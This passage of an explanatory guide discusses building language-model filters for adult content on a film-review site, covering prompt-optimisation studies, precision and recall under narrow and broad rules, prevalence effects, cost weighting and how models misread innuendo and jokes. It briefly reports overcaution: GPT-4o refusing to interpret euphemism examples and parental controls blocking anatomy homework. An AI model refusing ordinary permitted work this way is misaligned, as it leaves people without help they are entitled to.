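The reported spread is about 2 points either way for GPT-4 Turbo and 4 for GPT-3.5, so the difference between 88.4% and 87.3% could easily be chance. The loss of more than 10 points without the error analysis is much harder to attribute to chance. Earlier work on OPRO had found that showing errors to the rewriting model didn't help. Levi and colleagues suggest that moderation differs from the general benchmarks behind that finding. This is plausible, because a list of wrong answers about innuendo shows where the user draws the line, which a list of arithmetic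 mistakes can't do. Spoilers and adult content both depend on hints, so the error analysis probably matters for adult content too, but nobody measured that in this study.

### What the accuracy measures

An accuracy of 88.4% on 500 reviews means that the program's instruction and the hidden rule led to the same answer about 442 times. In the GPT-4 Turbo column, the same model applied both the instruction and the rule. The score does not use any human judgments of the reviews.

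So if GPT-4 Turbo does not flag "not for the rowing" as suggestive, the reference label is no, even though the rule calls for yes, and an instruction earns a point if the model misses the remark again. If the model applies the clause on relationships literally, the two sisters count as a positive case, and an instruction loses a point if it produces the sensible answer of no.

GPT-4 Turbo made the reference labels using the long rule, so the same model given the same rule in the test would score close to 100%. The experiment can therefore only show how closely a rewritten instruction reproduces that one set of decisions, not whether the long rule is better than the short question at protecting children or anyone else.

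Levi and colleagues wanted to know whether a program can recover a preference from labelled examples. The design is reasonable for that question, because a simulated user that applies one written rule is cheap to run and fairly consistent.

Real users' labels are harder to match. In *Promptimizer*, Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) had 16 people build filters for YouTube comments. Each person chose one of two deliberately vague descriptions, such as one of political hate speech, and labelled 200 comments according to their own reading of it. Half of these labels were used to test the filters. After three rounds of revision, filters from an automatic optimiser agreed with their owners' labels 63.0% of the time, and filters whose owners had steered the revisions agreed 63.8% of the time. The tasks and models differ from those in the 2024 study, so comparing 63% with 88% gives only a rough sense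 of the gap. Still, the gap is large enough that a site shouldn't expect a filter to match its own staff's labels as well as it matches a model's.

### Later methods and doubtful labels

By 2026 many programs could rewrite instructions, but it had become less clear that they were worth using. Cui and colleagues at Amazon compared several on eight classification datasets. A prompt with 20 varied labelled examples and no rewriting averaged 85.6% accuracy. Three of the rewriting methods, including their own, averaged between 85.4% and 85.7%, and a fourth averaged only 82.2%. They also cite another 2026 study, which found prompt optimisation "statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip" across four tasks.

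Their own method, ERGO, did best when most errors came from one confusion that a sentence could clear up. For example, one dataset of questions sorted by type puts questions about companies under "human beings", which the label's name doesn't suggest. ERGO used a single error about a Japanese electronics company to generate a rule that corrected the classification of more than 25 test questions.

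Its result on hate speech is more relevant here. Accuracy rose from 68% to 88.6% in three rounds, as ERGO added the rule that profanity alone isn't hate speech and that the text has to target people for their identity. Cui and colleagues note that this rule fits one dataset and that others may need a different one. The gain is also less impressive given that the 20 examples reached about 85% on the same data without any rewriting. And the new rule excluded too much, missing some gendered slurs that a rival method's broader definition caught. As a precaution, ERGO shows the rewriting model correct answers as well as errors, because otherwise the model tends to extend a new rule so far that it causes errors on cases the old instruction handled.

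Like the convention about companies, "remarks on an actor's looks count" is arbitrary, comes up repeatedly, and can be stated in one sentence, so a program could learn it from a few labelled errors. A program couldn't learn "significant implications" this way if annotators can't agree on which implications are significant, because their labels would contain no single boundary to find.

All these methods need somebody to supply the labels. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) criticise earlier optimisers, including that of Levi and colleagues, for generally assuming that correct labels exist and that the user's standard does not change. They asked 20 people to improve an instruction for rating the sentiment of tweets without labelling any examples first. The participants read the model's output, revised the instruction and tried again. After four or more rounds, only 9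 of the 20 had improved the model's accuracy, measured against labels they made themselves at the end. DSPy, a widely used optimiser, also struggled when given the few labels that participants had confirmed along the way.

Two of the same researchers then looked, with others, for the cheapest useful form of human input. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, worked with two education experts who were sorting tutors' remarks into 30 categories. Six models from different companies first labelled thousands of remarks under an early version of the experts' instructions. The researchers scored the disagreement on each remark as

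D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

where n is the number of models, p is the share of them that chose a given label, and the sum runs over the labels chosen. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they all choose different labels. With a yes/no label and six models, a five-to-one vote gives 0.25 and a three-to-three vote 0.39, which is the maximum. A review site could skip the formula and sort its reviews by how close the vote was.

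The experts then gave their input on contested material in three ways, and a model turned it into new instructions. The accuracy figures are for 4,032 remarks on which the experts had earlier agreed a label:

| Instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model without the experts | 53.1% |
| Revised by a model, with experts checking and editing some of the changes (better variant) | 53.7% |
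| Revised from experts' answers to a model's questions (best variant) | 60.5% |
| Revised from experts' labels and reasons for 120 contested remarks | 64.9% |
| The experts' own final version, after six months | 57.8% |

In an earlier trial on other data, two automatic optimisers without expert labels made the instructions worse. Their versions scored 48.7% and 51.2%, compared with 55.0% for the starting version. A model can use a disagreement to detect that a boundary is unclear, but not to determine which side the experts would choose.

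Labelling the contested remarks took each expert under three hours, but by then each had spent about 300 hours on the project and knew the categories thoroughly, so the result doesn't show that three hours can replace six months. The study also covers only one project with two experts. Still, the low score for checking a model's proposed changes is a useful warning, because busy editors would probably like that method best.

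People also change their minds while they label. In the study of YouTube comments, some participants realised during the revisions that they had mislabelled earlier comments, and complained that the automatic optimiser kept learning from the old labels. All 16 participants preferred to steer the revisions themselves, although they found it mentally demanding and the accuracy was about the same.

Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) at Google built a system around this habit, for images instead of text. *Agile Deliberation* lets people start with a vague idea such as "healthy food" and decide what it covers by judging borderline pictures, such as a salad covered in creamy dressing. In 18 sessions, the resulting classifiers scored 7.5% higher on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, than classifiers based on a model's automatic breakdown of the idea.

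They also point out that a model that proposes borderline cases on its own may "overlook idiosyncratic user preferences", a weakness that applies to the second step of the 2024 program. Given a question about adult content, a model would readily produce reviews with nudity or innuendo, but it might never produce one that calls an inspector handsome. The annotator would then have no chance to say that such remarks count. The image system therefore searches real pictures for borderline cases, sorts them into groups, and favours the groups in which the user's corrections have been most informative. A review site could do something similar by mixing real reviews into each batch.

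Other designs add checks to the loop. *SIPDO* (2025) describes a program that tests each repaired instruction against every synthetic case so far before accepting the change. This guards against new clauses that break old ones, but it could cause problems when labels are inconsistent. If one annotator has flagged "ridiculously handsome" and another has passed "very good-looking", only an instruction with an absurd exception satisfies both. The program in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) generates new cases only when rewriting has stopped helping, and it keeps only those that pass a verification step.

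*CALICO* (2026), which describes a system for researchers who label text, has the most useful idea for disputed labels. The system sets aside part of the experts' labels, uses them exactly once to compare the first and final instructions, and reports agreement with each person separately. Suppose two of Back Row's editors disagree about shirtless actors, and the final instruction matches one of them on 90% of the reviews and the other on 70%. A combined figure of 80% would make the filter look moderately good and hide the fact that the program had adopted one editor's view. With separate figures, the site could see this and decide whether it wanted that view.

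## What widening or narrowing the rule does to precision and recall

Suppose Back Row's editors settle their disagreement about shirtless actors by adding a sentence to the instruction, and the next day the model flags nearly six times as many reviews. The editors can't tell from the count alone whether the filter has improved, because a new sentence can have three effects. It can change which reviews count as positive cases. It can act like a lower threshold, so that the model flags more reviews of every kind but still ranks them in the same order by how likely they are to contain adult content. Or it can change that order, so that some reviews move above others that used to rank higher.

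### Telling the three effects apart

The reviews and scores below are invented. The original question is "Does this review contain sexual content?", and the site flags any review that scores above 0.5.

| Review | Original question | With "If in doubt, answer yes" | With "Count innuendo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They have sex in the lighthouse, and the camera stays put." | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| "There's a bit of nudity in the sauna." | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
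| "So much kissing." | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| "The gardener can prune my hedge any time." | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| "Lovely songs, weak ending." | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

"If in doubt, answer yes" triples the odds of a yes (the score divided by one minus the score) for every review. The order of the reviews stays the same, so the site could have got the same two flags from the original question by lowering its threshold to 0.25. "Count innuendo" leaves four scores unchanged and raises the gardener review from fourth place to second. No threshold on the original scores would flag the gardener review without also flagging the sauna review.

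The model's scores don't show whether a new rule has changed which reviews count as adult content, so someone has to label the same reviews under both the old rule and the new one. A good innuendo clause changes both which reviews count and how the model ranks them. If the model ignored the clause, its flags would stay the same but recall would fall, because the gardener review would now count as adult content and the model would still miss it.

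Real models don't follow the table exactly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and varied the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should lower the threshold for answering "AI". It did in 48 of 72 comparisons, but in the other 24 the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share was stated. The models' ability to tell the two kinds of text apart also changed slightly, in no consistent direction.

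The size of the shift was much harder to predict. Five of the six models trained as assistants moved further than the stated shares justified, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.9 in log-odds. So a sentence such as "About 2% of our reviews contain adult content" would probably reduce flags, but the site would have to guess by how much. If the model returns scores, it is safer to use labelled reviews to choose a threshold that meets a target for precision, recall or cost, as *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* describes.

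Arbitrary details of the prompt can also make a model more or less likely to flag. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked models to answer (A) for "flag" and (B) for "do not flag", then swapped the letters. In 4 of 12 combinations of model and test set, the swap turned a tendency to flag too much into one to flag too little, or the reverse. Rewording the instruction did this in only one combination. The models were small and are now old, but the check is easy to repeat on a newer model.

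Some models return only yes or no. *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs* (Yoon, Bulovic and Miller, 2025) ranks texts with such models by showing the model two texts at a time and asking which fits the category better. Each text gains or loses points as a chess player does, and the ranking settled after 10 to 20 rounds. Since one round takes about as much computation as labelling every text once, the method suits a test set better than live traffic.

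Yoon and colleagues also tried telling the model which mistake was worse. They tested this on two tasks, one about grammar and one about medical claims. Warning the model against false positives did not usefully raise precision on either task, and warning it against false negatives raised recall only on the grammar task. Current models may respond better, but a site shouldn't assume that an instruction like "be careful not to over-flag" has any effect until it has compared the flags with and without it.

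### Ten thousand reviews, two rules, two targets

The numbers in this example are invented. A site has 10,000 reviews, of which 50 are explicit, 150 are suggestive and 9,800 are clean. The site tries a narrow rule to flag explicit content and a broad rule to flag suggestive content as well.

| Flags | Explicit (50) | Suggestive (150) | Clean (9,800) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | 45 | 15 | 20 | 80 |
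| Broad rule | 49 | 120 | 294 | 463 |

Precision and recall for two possible targets are as follows.

| | If only explicit reviews count | If suggestive reviews count too |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | precision 56%, recall 90% | precision 75%, recall 30% |
| Broad rule | precision 11%, recall 98% | precision 37%, recall 84.5% |

The narrow rule's precision rises from 56% to 75% when the target widens, even though it flags the same 80 reviews. Fifteen of those reviews are suggestive, and flagging them is correct only under the wider target. The rule's recall drops from 90% to 30% because there are now 200 reviews to find instead of 50.

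Within either column, where the target stays fixed, the broader rule has the usual effect of raising recall and lowering precision. If the site instead scores each rule against its own target, broadening the rule lowers precision from 56% to 37% and also lowers recall, from 90% to 84.5%, because innuendo is harder to catch than plain description. Those scores measure how well the model carries out each instruction. To choose a filter for a settled purpose, the site should compare the rules within one column.

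If the broad rule keeps all the narrow rule's flags, it adds 383 more. Of these, 109 (about two in seven) are correct under the broad target, but only 4 are correct under the narrow target. A moderator checking the added flags for explicit content would therefore read about 96 reviews for each explicit one found.

The correct label depends on the rule only for the 150 suggestive reviews. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests image filters, gives a model credit for such an item only if the model allows it under the permissive policy and blocks it under the strict one. By that standard, the model in the example gets credit for 105 of the 150 reviews, or 70%. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) shows why separate scores for each criterion aren't enough. In its illustration, a model that gives the same answers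 under two criteria is right on two texts in three under each criterion, but right under both for only one text in three.

Their results on real social media comments also show how much accuracy and recall can change with the criterion. When the criterion was offensive wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 57% and a recall of 91%. When it was the writer's harmful intent, accuracy rose to 92% and recall fell to 25%. The reference labels came from another model's ratings, so the exact values are uncertain. Even so, reporting only the 92% accuracy would hide the low recall.

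With yes/no flags only, a site can still estimate how much of a change resembles a moved threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas from signal-detection theory, where H is recall, FA is the false positive rate, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

A model with a higher sensitivity (d′) is better at separating positive cases from the rest, and one with a higher criterion (c) is more reluctant to flag. Dong and colleagues needed both numbers to describe how models decide whether to use a software tool. Two models had almost the same accuracy, 65% and 64%, although one rarely used the tool and the other used it on most examples.

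When both suggestive and explicit reviews count as adult content, changing from the narrow to the broad rule lowers c from 1.70 to 0.43 and raises d′ from 2.35 to 2.90 across the 10,000 reviews. The model flags more readily and also better separates suggestive and explicit reviews from clean ones. When only explicit reviews count, c falls from 0.71 to −0.16 and d′ falls from 3.98 to 3.79, so the model again flags more readily but separates explicit reviews from the rest slightly less well.

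The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width, which is doubtful when one group contains both sex scenes and jokes about hedges. The site can check more directly by using the scores to lower the narrow rule's threshold until it also flags 463 reviews, then counting the positive cases among them. If the narrow rule then finds 120 of the 200 positive cases, the broad rule finds 49 more because it ranks the reviews better, not because its threshold is looser.

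### When an added clause improves both

If the target stays fixed and the old flags are kept, adding flags can't lower recall. It raises precision if the share of correct flags among the additions is higher than the filter's current precision. Of the flags the broad rule adds, 28% are correct, well below the narrow rule's precision of 75%, so the broad rule has lower precision.

A more specific clause could raise both precision and recall. Suppose the site adds "Count a reviewer's sexual wish about an actor or character" to the narrow rule and gets 50 new flags, of which 40 are right. Precision rises from 75% to 77% and recall from 30% to 50%. An exception can make the broad rule more precise. If 100 of its 294 wrong flags come from reviews that merely mention an 18 certificate, a sentence excluding those reviews would raise precision from 37% to 47% without losing a positive case, provided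 that the model applies the exception only to them.

In the Bluesky study, Majumdar and colleagues found that precision and recall both rose when Llama Guard received Bluesky's policy in place of its own categories. On random posts, it caught more unsafe posts while flagging fewer posts overall, 7.5% instead of 11.5%, which moving a threshold cannot do. That gain amounts to only about two unsafe posts, but precision also rose from 61% to 66%, and recall from 47% to 52%, on 1,000 posts chosen for their similarity to moderated ones, about a third of which were unsafe.

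A longer rule isn't necessarily broader. The general-purpose models in that study flagged the most when they had only short label definitions. Adding the detailed rules, which include exceptions such as crude language that attacks nobody, roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. About 95% of decisions on random posts stayed the same whatever the level of detail, but only 2.7% of those posts were unsafe, so the decisions that changed outnumbered the unsafe posts.

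Other evidence is more mixed. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) built definitions from interchangeable clauses, such as one on implicit hate or one on exceptions, kept the rest of the wording identical, and scored three small models on fixed labels. More detail sometimes reduced misses and sometimes reduced false alarms, and the same clause didn't help every model. Fixed labels isolate a clause's effect on the model, but they also penalise a clause meant to change what counts as hate speech. If the original labellers counted insults to a person's opinions and the new definition excludes them, a model that follows the new definition loses points.

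*Policy Over Purpose* similarly found that added definitions improved some judgments about reclaimed slurs and worsened others, with models often restating the definition instead of considering the context. For sexual content, a more detailed policy may help little. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a program that researches and drafts a fuller policy. The fuller policy raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 on one model, but the difference for the sexual category was within 0.01. The paper attributes this to the category already being well specified. That may be true of explicit material, but F1 can also stay steady when a gain in recall is offset by a loss in precision.

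### Why rare positive cases lower precision

Precision follows from three other numbers. Let N be the number of reviews, π the prevalence, R the recall and F the false positive rate. The site has πN positive cases, and the filter flags RπN of them. It has (1 − π)N other reviews, and the filter wrongly flags F(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the right flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

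For the broad rule with suggestive reviews counted, π is 0.02, R is 0.845, and F is 294 out of 9,800, or 0.03. Correct flags make up 0.0169 of all reviews and false flags make up 0.0294, so precision is 0.0169 / 0.0463, or 37%. If the site tests the same filter on a set that is half positive cases and half clean reviews, only π changes, and precision rises to 0.845 / (0.845 + 0.03), or about 97%.

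The narrow rule's precision would be about 99% on the same half-and-half test set, so two rules with precisions of 75% and 37% in use would look almost equally precise. Accuracy on that set would also rank them in the wrong order for live traffic. The broad rule is right 91% of the time on the test set and the narrow rule 65%, but on the real mix the narrow rule is right 98.4% of the time and the broad rule 96.75%. A filter that flagged nothing would be right 98% of the time on the real mix.

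The ROC plot, a common chart of classifier performance, has a related weakness. It shows recall against the false positive rate, and false positive rates of 0.2% and 3% appear close together on it. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that ROC plots can mislead when positive cases are rare, and recommend plotting precision against recall.

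A site that has only a balanced test set can correct its precision figure afterwards by reweighting the right and wrong flags to match the real prevalence, as *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) does. With 200 positive cases and 200 clean reviews, the broad rule would make about 169 right flags and 6 wrong ones. Each right flag gets a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 and each wrong one a weight of 0.98 / 0.5, which brings precision back to 37%. But this result depends on just six wrongly flagged reviews. With three, the corrected precision would be 53%, and with nine it would be 28%.

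Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect with a program that looks for official economic announcements in stock-market prices. Its precision averaged 95.5% on two lists of dates where most or all entries were real announcements, but was 18.3% on a third list, where about one date in ten marked a real announcement. The formula predicted 17.7% for the third list, using that list's own prevalence and recall. They conclude that recall and the false positive rate carry over from one collection to another, while precision does not.

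That conclusion holds only if the negative cases are equally difficult in both collections. Gemma 4's precision with the full Bluesky policy was 42% on random posts and 87% on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, where 83.7% were unsafe. Solving the formula for the false positive rate gives between 2% and 3% on the random posts and roughly 74% on the moderated ones. If the rate had been the same in both sets, precision on the moderated posts would have been above 99%. Bluesky's own system had flagged the safe posts in the moderated set, so they were probably far more confusing than an ordinary post.

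The same can happen with reviews. If the clean half of a test set consists of plain praise for the soundtrack, the measured false positive rate will be lower than the actual rate on a site full of reviews of erotic thrillers.

### Weighing a missed review against a wrongly hidden one

Precision and recall can't settle which rule is better until the site decides how much each mistake matters. Hu combines the two mistakes into a single cost:

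cost = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here FA is the false positive rate, Miss is the share of positive cases that the filter misses, and λ is the number of wrongly flagged items that are as bad as one missed item. For the 10,000 reviews, counting suggestive ones as adult content, the weighted error total is 20 + 140λ under the narrow rule, 294 + 31λ under the broad rule, and 200λ with no filter.

| λ | No filter | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
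|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 160 | 325 |
| 2.5 | 500 | 370 | 372 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1,420 | 604 |

The broad rule adds 109 right flags and 274 wrong ones, so it is better when missing a review is more than about 2.5 times as bad as wrongly hiding one. If only explicit reviews count, it adds 4 right flags and 379 wrong ones, so missing a review would have to be about 95 times as bad.

At λ = 1, the broad rule produces a higher weighted error than having no filter. Real models can also do worse than no filter. In Hu's tests of general harmful content, OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items but had a low false positive rate of about 10%, and it had the lowest weighted error of the models tested when harmful content made up 5% or less. By the same formula, at a prevalence of 2%, having no filter would have produced an even lower weighted error unless one miss counted for more than about ten false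 alarms.

Using a single λ counts a missed sex scene and a missed pun as equally bad. The site can weigh them separately, since the broad rule's extra flags fall on 4 explicit reviews, 105 suggestive ones and 274 harmless ones. If missing a pun is about as bad as hiding one harmless review, missing an explicit review would have to be 42 times as bad to justify the change. Editors will find it easier to answer a question such as "Would you hide three harmless reviews to catch one more joke like the gardener's?" than to choose a value for λ.

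Their answer should depend on what a flag does. Back Row's label mainly controls the under-13 view, so a mistaken flag there hides one opinion about a film from a child. If a site deletes flagged reviews, a mistake removes the review for its writer and every reader. Yelp adopted a "do no harm" approach for its photo filter and accepted lower recall, partly because wrongly removing a valid photo matters a good deal to a business that has few. Similarly, losing one review matters much more to a film with three reviews than to a film with three thousand.

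It also matters which reviews the filter hides by mistake. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) reprints the US rule on consumer reviews. A business that holds back reviews for being negative may not misrepresent the ones it displays as most or all of those it received. It may hold back obscene, vulgar or sexually explicit reviews if it applies the criteria equally to all reviews, regardless of sentiment. The maximum penalty listed in the letter is $53,088 per violation. The rule doesn't specify what happens when the written criterion is neutral but a model applies it more often to angry reviews. A shop could check for this by comparing the share of negative reviews among its wrong flags with their share on the whole site.

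Filtering in two stages can reduce both wrong flags and missed adult content. Yelp tuned the first stage of its photo system for recall and the second for precision, then hid the remaining suspicious photos until a moderator had looked at them. In the review example, the broad rule's 463 flagged reviews would go to a second filter. Of these, 37% contain adult content, compared with 2% of all reviews. If the second filter kept 90% of the right flags and 10% of the wrong ones, about 152 right and 29 wrong flags would remain, with a precision of 84% and an overall recall of 76%. The 10% is optimistic because the clean reviews that reach the second stage are the ones the first stage wrongly flagged, like the safe posts that Bluesky had moderated. The site would therefore have to measure the second filter on those reviews and not on a random sample.

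## Innuendo, jokes and remarks about looks

A narrow rule and a broad one differ mostly on reviews that never describe sex directly. Some hint at it, and others only mention a subject that a model may associate with it. Each invented review below comes with one wording of the instruction that would get it flagged and one that would not.

| Kind | Invented review | Wording that flags it | Wording that lets it through |
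|---|---|---|---|
| Double meaning | (Of a tent) "Up in seconds, which is more than I can say for my husband." | "Count double meanings" | "Count only plain descriptions of sexual acts" |
| Euphemism | "By the interval, the vicar and the widow know each other in the biblical sense." | "Count sexual acts, in plain words or in code" | "Count only sexually explicit language" |
| Joke with a sexual point | "My parents rented this on their honeymoon. They never saw the end, and I arrived nine months later." | "Count jokes about sex, however gentle" | "Ignore light-hearted jokes without sexual detail" |
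| Compliment on a body | "Two stars for the script and three for the lifeguard's shoulders." | "Count remarks on how attractive an actor is" | "Count remarks about a body only if they express a sexual wish" |
| Neutral account of a sexual plot | "A married librarian has an affair with her piano tuner." | "Count any mention of a sexual relationship" | "Ignore plot summary without sexual detail" |
| Quoted line | "'Careful, it's still hot,' says the blacksmith, and he doesn't mean the horseshoe. Dreadful." | "Treat a quoted line as the reviewer's own" | "Ignore lines that the reviewer quotes to criticise" |
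| Health product or underwear | "Finally, a nursing bra I can undo with one hand." | "Count any mention of underwear or intimate body parts" | "Ignore the ordinary use of clothing and health products" |
| Gay or trans people | "My wife and I both cried when the two grooms danced." | "Count taboo relationships" | "Apply the same standard whatever people's sex or gender" |

### Finding a double meaning

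To flag the tent review, a model has to notice that "up" applies to the husband as well as the tent, find the sexual reading, and decide whether the reviewer meant it. The last step is the hardest, because a husband who isn't up on a camping trip may be asleep. A human reader would guess from the product, the neatness of the comparison, and how people usually write on that site. If the site sends the model the review text without the product's name, the model lacks the best of these clues.

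*Jokes Aside* (De Ponte, 2026) summarises a theory of how such jokes work. The punchline clashes with the obvious first reading but fits a second, hidden one, which should seem odd, inappropriate or taboo. A joke-rating program from 2019 estimated the taboo part with "word sexiness", which compares how often a word appears in sexual texts with how often it appears in general use. That would be little help with the tent review, whose words are all ordinary.

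Models can also find a second meaning where there is none. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) replaced the punning word in 200 puns so that the joke no longer worked. For example, "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on", became "Long fairy tales have a tendency to brag gone". They then asked seven models whether the altered versions were puns. GPT-4o, the best overall, correctly answered no for only 33% of the versions with a similar-sounding replacement, and for 59% when the replacement was a synonym of the hidden meaning, such as "prolong". All the models were right about 80% of the time or more on random sentences, so the joke-like form of the altered puns probably misled them.

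A review filter can mistakenly flag an innuendo that the reviewer didn't intend. For example, a paintbrush review that reads "Stiff at first, but it softens once it's wet" is probably meant literally.

Zangari and Marcuzzo report that precision on a set of joke-like sentences rose 9.8% when the models had to justify a yes by naming the pun word and the word it suggested. A site could ask for the suspicious phrase and both of its readings, so that a moderator could quickly dismiss a far-fetched one. Native speakers who reviewed 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers in the study found 66 such readings, where the context didn't support the claimed meaning.

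These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are probably better. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), which tested implied meaning in Slovene, found that the best closed models were at or near human level, though their training data may have included the original versions of the tests. Smaller open models were somewhat behind, which matters to a site that wants a cheap model to read every review. Puns and implied meaning are only stand-ins for sexual innuendo, so neither study gives an error rate that a review site could use.

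### Euphemism and slang

A euphemism is easier in one respect, because the writer intends only one meaning and the model just has to recognise it. A current model should recognise "in the biblical sense" because the phrase is old. Recent or local slang is harder.

Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content*, studied Spanish-language reggaeton and trap songs, which use a lot of slang. One expert labelled 100 songs, half as sexually explicit and half as not, and listed the phrases behind each "explicit" label. The list includes a line about knowing a partner's favourite poses, so the "explicit" class contains a good deal of suggestive content. The researchers then fine-tuned a GPT model, continuing its training on the labelled songs. They tested it, gave it feedback on its errors, and tested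 it again on different songs.

| Test | Explicit songs found | Other songs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 songs, before feedback | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| 30 different songs, after feedback | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Precision rose from 86% to 100% and recall fell from 80% to 73%. The gain in precision, which the paper calls striking, comes from two songs and the drop in recall from one, so chance could explain both. The three songs missed in the first test are more informative, because they all conveyed sex through slang and implicit references.

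The researchers also compared the fine-tuned model with standard ChatGPT on about 50 other songs. The fine-tuned model matched the expert on 59.2% of them and ChatGPT on 55.1%, a gap of about 4 points. The researchers report a lead of about 14 points, apparently because they subtracted ChatGPT's rate of disagreement with the expert, 44.9%, from the fine-tuned model's rate of agreement. The percentages fit 29 and 27 songs out of 49, so the fine-tuned model may have matched the expert on only two more songs than ChatGPT did.

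More worryingly, the fine-tuned model had been right on 83% and 87% of the songs in the smaller tests. The later songs may have been harder, or the expert may have used a different standard. There was only one expert, so it's unknown how often a second would have agreed.

A model may also refuse to answer. In *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (2025), which used sets of drug, weapon and sexual euphemisms, GPT-4o declined to interpret the examples and cited its content policy. If a site's software treats every answer except "yes" as "no", any review the model refuses to judge will go unflagged.

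Coded language isn't proof of adult content. *'임신·자궁'이 민감한 단어?* (김, 2026), a Korean news report on a BBC story about women's health, describes people writing "seggs" instead of "sex" to get past platforms' filters. A rule that treats all disguised spellings as suspicious would flag reviews by some people who adopted those spellings because an earlier filter had wrongly blocked them.

### Compliments, plot summaries and quoted lines

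Flagging these reviews correctly depends on why the reviewer refers to sex or someone's looks. The remark about the lifeguard's shoulders suggests attraction, whereas "He finally has the shoulders for an Olympic swimmer" is about casting. The film-review rule's clause on attractiveness should cover only the first. A model that flags mentions of body parts might flag both, and would miss "I'd watch that man read a bus timetable", which names no body part.

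The librarian review mentions an affair but gives no detail. The likely error is to flag it because "affair" is a sexual topic, even under a rule that exempts plot summary. In the blacksmith review, a model could instead miss the innuendo, because the blacksmith's line is harmless on its own and the sexual meaning comes from the reviewer's comment that the blacksmith doesn't mean the horseshoe. The model needs to read the line and the comment together, since the comment makes little sense without the line.

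An older study of chatbot conversations, *Facilitating Pornographic Text Detection for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Distillation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), contains examples of both kinds of error. The researchers collected role-play chats and had four small language models vote on whether each passage was pornographic. ChatGPT labelled the undecided passages, and GPT-4 checked the labels in the test set. The researchers then used about 122,000 passages to train a classifier based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model.

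On 2,000 test passages, the classifier had a precision of 85.2% and a recall of 88.8%. Pornographic passages made up 38% of the test set but only 11% of the training data. If they had made up 11% of the test set too, the same error rates would give a precision of about 53%.

Qiu and colleagues trained five versions of the classifier from different random starting points. All five flagged a character who danced "sensually" and another who pulled down their pants, although GPT-4 had labelled both passages as normal. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the single word "sensually" caused the first flag. Three of the five did not flag an exchange that GPT-4 had labelled as pornographic, in which the user leads a chatbot naked to the shower and it promises a memorable night. The reader has to infer what happens next.

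GPT-4 may have mislabelled the shower exchange. The study defines pornographic text as explicit description meant to arouse, and the exchange stops before anything explicit happens. GPT-4 seems to have applied a broader definition. No panel of people labelled the test set independently.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) reports similar errors in a product for families. Borderline sexual text sometimes got through when it avoided explicit terms. The controls also blocked harmless requests for help with anatomy homework and for historical analysis that quoted slurs. This overblocking was worst when a request contained keywords from a forbidden category, even if its educational purpose was clear.

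### Two opposite rules about jokes

The honeymoon joke contains no sexual word, so to understand it a model has to connect the honeymoon, the unfinished film and the birth nine months later. Whether the model should then flag the review depends on policy, and two published rules conflict. Under the film-review rule, light-hearted adult jokes count as adult content. A rule published in *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) exempts "light-hearted or non-explicit innuendo that does not become explicit or disrespectful".

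Lattice is a program that writes guardrails, in this case rules for spotting harmful chatbot conversations. It starts with labelled conversations (100 in the experiment) and tests its rules on simulated versions of them. It narrows a rule that flags something harmless, and widens a rule or adds another when the rules miss something harmful. The exemption for innuendo presumably came from narrowing a rule after false alarms. That rule still covers explicit sexual content, requests for increasingly offensive jokes, and jokes that "trivialize sexual violence".

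The final rules reached an F1 of 91% on 652 new conversations. The test covered harmful content in general, so the score is not evidence that the exemption for innuendo works.

One reason to count gentle jokes as adult content is that a child can learn as much from a joke as from a plain statement, and children repeat jokes. Counting them all also avoids arguments about tone, since two moderators may agree that the honeymoon review is about sex but disagree about whether a slightly cruder version is still light-hearted. A school that has promised parents a strict filter might reasonably accept losing some funny reviews.

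The exemption makes sense partly because most of these jokes do little harm and people enjoy reading them. It also protects against the models' tendency to find jokes that aren't there. The site doesn't have to determine whether the paintbrush review contains an innuendo, as it would under the strict rule, because a mild one would be allowed anyway. The exemption is therefore the better default for a general film or shopping site.

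Tone alone is a poor test under either rule, because people can joke about assault light-heartedly. Lattice's separate clause on sexual violence covers such jokes. Its rule also exempts conversations that are "playful or consensual" and those in which the participants express mutual respect. These exemptions don't suit reviews, because a review has only one participant and the waiter or actor it mentions hasn't consented to anything.

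### Sexual health and underwear

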